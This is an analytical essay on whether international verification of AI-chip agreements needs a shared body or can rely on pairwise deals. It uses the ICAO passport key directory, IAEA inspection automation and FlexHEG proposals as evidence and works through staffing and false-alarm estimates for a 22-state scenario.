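Two governments can start checking each other without waiting for anyone else. They can limit their agreement to the chips they care about, and they need no headquarters or voting rules. Koremenos and colleagues note that most bilateral treaties have no formal organization, and that negotiations slow down as more states take part. Because the technology changes quickly, starting a year earlier may matter more than having a neater structure later.

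Reciprocity is also simpler in pairwise deals. If one partner blocks the other's landmark servers, the other can do the same the next day without persuading a committee, and the damage can stay within the pair. In a three-member treaty, punishing one state may require the other two to suspend their own cooperation, a problem that Koremenos and colleagues take from earlier work on arms control. Pairwise deals are easy to leave, too, which may persuade a cautious government to sign one.

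These advantages may be smaller in practice than in theory. Koremenos and colleagues expected states to restrict membership when cheating was a serious problem, but all three case studies that examined this prediction contradicted it. In one of their examples, German factories pollute a river that flows into the Netherlands, and leaving Germany out of the agreement would not help the Dutch. Similarly, a state that leaves a pairwise arrangement because its partner is cheating loses access to the partner's data centers, and the forbidden training can continue.

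Pairwise deals also give a host more control over its secrets while it has few partners, because it knows which government receives its data and can negotiate what that government sees. But if all 22 governments make deals with each other, each host has to let in 21 others, any of which could leak. A single inspectorate with a small, vetted staff might then protect the host's secrets better.

The objection to a distant bureaucracy remains strong. States worry that an international agency will waste money or gradually expand its authority, and its founding rules are hard to change. Koremenos and colleagues cite Japan and Germany, which still lack permanent seats on the Security Council because of a decision made in 1944–45. A body founded in 2027 might give vetoes to the states leading in AI that year and still use the same list in 2047.

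### Whether FlexHEG needs an international body

Aarne and Petrie believe FlexHEG would eventually need "some form of international body or forum". They accept that the first devices might be improvised for particular chips without one. Over time, states would worry more about attacks on the system. The body would then have to establish a trusted design, oversee production, keep the registry and decide which chips needed which kind of oversight. National intelligence agencies would look for violations and probably report them to the body, much as they do with nuclear weapons technology.

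A skeptic could accept every task on this list and still see no need for a treaty organization. A small standards group could publish an open design and hire a contractor to distribute public keys and revocation lists. Each state would run its own verifier and reach its own conclusions. The major powers could send their own people to watch the factories, which Aarne and Petrie also allow. If rival blocs duplicated the security processors, neither would have to trust a neutral party to design them. Koremenos and colleagues offer some theoretical support for this view, saying that the institutions states need are often minimal and may only supply information for bilateral bargains.

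This plan is convincing for standards and keys but less so for the registry, because a standards group could not make a reluctant government declare its chips. The plan also gives nobody the authority to decide who is right when one national verifier reports a violation and another reports none. Two powers might tolerate that, because each would act on its own conclusion anyway, but twenty other states would have to decide which verifier to believe.

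Both sides can accept some kind of shared body, since a standards group that met regularly would already count as a "forum". They disagree about whether this body also needs inspectors and the authority to issue findings.

### Electronic passports and the shared key directory

Electronic passports are a good test of whether states stick with pairwise deals when checks are cheap. A passport's chip holds the traveler's details and a digital signature from the issuing state. A border computer checks the signature using that state's public keys and a list of revoked certificates. Once two states have exchanged keys and lists, they can check each other's passports automatically, without a third party.

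They nevertheless created a shared body. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, set up the Public Key Directory in 2007. ICAO (2022) told its members that exchanging keys in pairs becomes extremely difficult as more states issue electronic passports and need each other's keys sooner. With the directory, a state uploads its keys once and downloads everyone else's.

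Six states joined the directory on 19 March 2007, the earliest date in its membership list. The United States joined that November and China a year later. By September 2025 the directory had 107 participants, including Russia and Iran, according to ICAO. Linking every pair directly would take 5,671 separate exchanges.

The directory is also cheap. According to ICAO's *PKD Board Annual Report 2024* (2025), each participant paid $20,795 that year, down from almost $30,000 in 2019. Most of the fee goes to a contractor that operates the system, and the contractor's price list shows what happens when membership grows:

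| Participants | Operator's fee for each | Operator's total |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | $19,250 | $1.35 million |
| 80 | $16,850 | $1.35 million |
| 95 | $14,200 | $1.35 million |

The total cost stays the same as participants join, so each new one lowers the price for the others. This saving comes from the shared body, although people expect attestation to produce it. A state with 100 partners pays about $208 a year per partner, which might cover a few hours of an official's time.

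Some of the work still depends on people. A state's root key enters ICAO's master list at a formal ceremony, and in nine of the 17 ceremonies in 2024, a representative delivered the key in person in Montreal. Experienced members coach states that have trouble using the system. According to ICAO's *PKD Governance*, a board of fifteen members supervises the finances and contracts.

The directory also gives critics of bureaucracy some evidence. ICAO asked for bids for a replacement system in December 2023. The board's chair and ICAO staff completed a provisional acceptance test in November 2025 (ICAO, 2026), and the new system launched on 27 March 2026, according to ICAO. Replacing a working database therefore took more than two years. It was at least possible to change the contractor. Bundesdruckerei's *Ten years of safe travel worldwide* (2026) describes how the German company handed the work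 to Netrust.

Most states still combine pairwise exchange with downloads from the directory, according to ICAO's *ePassport Validation Roadmap Tool*. An AI agreement could likewise use a common source for most keys and direct exchange where a state wanted extra assurance.

This history counts against the idea that cheap checks are enough to keep states in pairwise deals. It also supports the skeptic's idea of a small standards group, because the directory distributes keys without inspecting anyone. If a government gives a spy a genuine passport in a false name, the signature is valid and the directory does not expose the deception. Rivals can share such a service because running it doesn't require deciding which of them is lying. ICAO existed long before electronic passports, whereas the parties to an AI agreement would have to find a suitable organization or create one.

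### How far automation reduced nuclear inspection

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), by contrast, was already an inspectorate when it began to automate. In 1998 it started sending data from some of its cameras and radiation detectors directly to headquarters. Software now picks out images that contain movement, but inspectors still examine them and decide whether they fit the facility's normal, reported operations.

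Remote monitoring seems to have directly saved little of inspectors' time. The agency estimated the saving at about 277 inspector days in 2010. Inspection work took about 13,000 calendar days in the field in 2014 (IAEA, 2015). The units differ, since an inspector day counts only time with access to a facility, but the saving was probably no more than a few percent.

Fieldwork did not shrink as the technology spread. By 2022 the agency was receiving more than 1,790 data streams from 32 states. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International reported that inspectors spent over 14,000 calendar days in the field the following year, slightly more than in 2014. The agency had more nuclear material to monitor, so automation may have prevented a larger increase. But across the years since 1980, more remote data streams were not associated with fewer inspector days, even after adjusting for changes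 in the number of facilities and agreements.

Inspector days did fall with a different change. After several years of close scrutiny, the IAEA can conclude that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. It can then inspect that state less often, such as by checking spent fuel at a power plant once a year instead of every three months. A 2004 estimate put the savings at around 5% of all inspector days, and around 20% at reactors and plants that make low-enriched fuel.

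That saving depended on a judgment about the whole state, which the agency could make once for all its members. In a full mesh of 22, each of a host's 21 partners would have to reach the same conclusion separately before the host got the full saving, and one suspicious partner could keep sending inspectors every three months.

The IAEA's other work also gives an idea of what people would still have to do after automation. In 2014 it collected more than 900 samples, analyzed more than 400 satellite images, and made 78 visits under the additional agreements that give inspectors wider access. It processed almost a million entries in states' accounts of their nuclear material and sent states almost 3,000 statements and reports. The regular budget for this work was €131 million, roughly 70 times what the passport directory collects in fees. Because chips, unlike uranium, can report on themselves,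 AI inspectors might be able to replace a larger share of their visits with automated reports. They would still have to look for undeclared sites, interpret odd results and explain their conclusions to governments.

### A procedure for choosing

The passport directory and the IAEA are very different shared bodies, and an agreement may need one without the other. States could decide which tasks to share by answering four questions in order, starting with the cheapest kind of body:

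1. Do the chips come from suppliers that every member trusts? If so, members can copy the suppliers' root certificates and keep working in pairs. If not, they should set up a standards group to examine designs and publish keys.
2. Will members accept each other's inspection results? If they will, they can divide the visits among themselves. If they won't, two or three states can each run their own inspections, but a larger group should look for a joint team.
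3. How many false alarms does a trial produce? At about one in 100,000 checks, each pair can deal with its own. At about one in 1,000, members should share the staff who investigate them.
4. Does anyone outside the pair have to act on a finding? If only the two partners will respond, each can rely on its own conclusion. If other members must impose a penalty, or decide whether to go on restraining their own AI work, they need an impartial panel.

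States that reject each other's inspection results have the most to gain from a joint team, but their distrust will also make it hard to agree on who should be in it. The procedure can therefore show that they need a joint team even when they can't form one.

The example of 22 states shows how much the answers matter. Suppose two rival powers have 100,000 AI chips each and 20 smaller states have 5,000 each. Checks are weekly and each false alarm takes the verifier two hours, as in the earlier alarm example.

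| | Two-power hub with 20 states | Full mesh of the same 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection programs if every partner runs its own | 82 | 462 |
| Inspection programs with one joint team | 22 | 22 |
| Alarm staff in total, at 1 false alarm in 1,000 checks | 229 | 328 |
| The same, at 1 in 100,000 | 2 | 3 |
| Alarm staff if one body investigates for everyone, at 1 in 1,000 | 16 | 16 |
| Foreign verifiers that can accuse a smaller state | 2 | 21 |

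In the hub, the two powers supply the chips and distrust each other, so the answer to the first question is a standards group. The answer to the second depends on whether the smaller states are content to let each power inspect the other. If they are, the number of inspection programs falls from 82 to 42, which the powers could manage without an inspectorate.

At the higher alarm rate, each power needs about ten people to investigate alarms from the other power and the 20 smaller states. Each smaller state also needs about ten, because it checks the same huge data centers as everyone else. A state with 5,000 chips would have as much of this work as one with 100,000. If the 20 smaller states shared one office, ten people could do the work of more than 200. At the lower alarm rate, they would have little reason to share an office.

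The last question would probably decide whether the hub lasted. If one power accused a smaller state and the other defended it, the remaining 19 states would have no evidence of their own and would tend to side with whichever power they depended on. A panel that could see both powers' evidence could give them an alternative, and it could be convened only for disputes. The hub therefore needs a standards group and a panel, possibly with a shared alarm office, but not a permanent inspectorate.

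The full mesh depends much more on trust. If its 22 members were close allies using the same trusted supplier, they could accept each other's inspections and cut the number of programs from 462 to 22. With few false alarms, they might need only a small secretariat. But close allies would have little reason to insist that every member check every other.

Distrust is the more likely reason for states to want a full mesh of pairwise deals, and in that case almost every answer favors a shared body. The states would need an examination of several suppliers, a joint inspection team, and a panel to handle accusations among 21 pairs of states. If they could not agree on inspectors, they could start with the standards group and the panel, then run a trial to measure the alarm rate before deciding who should do the remaining work.
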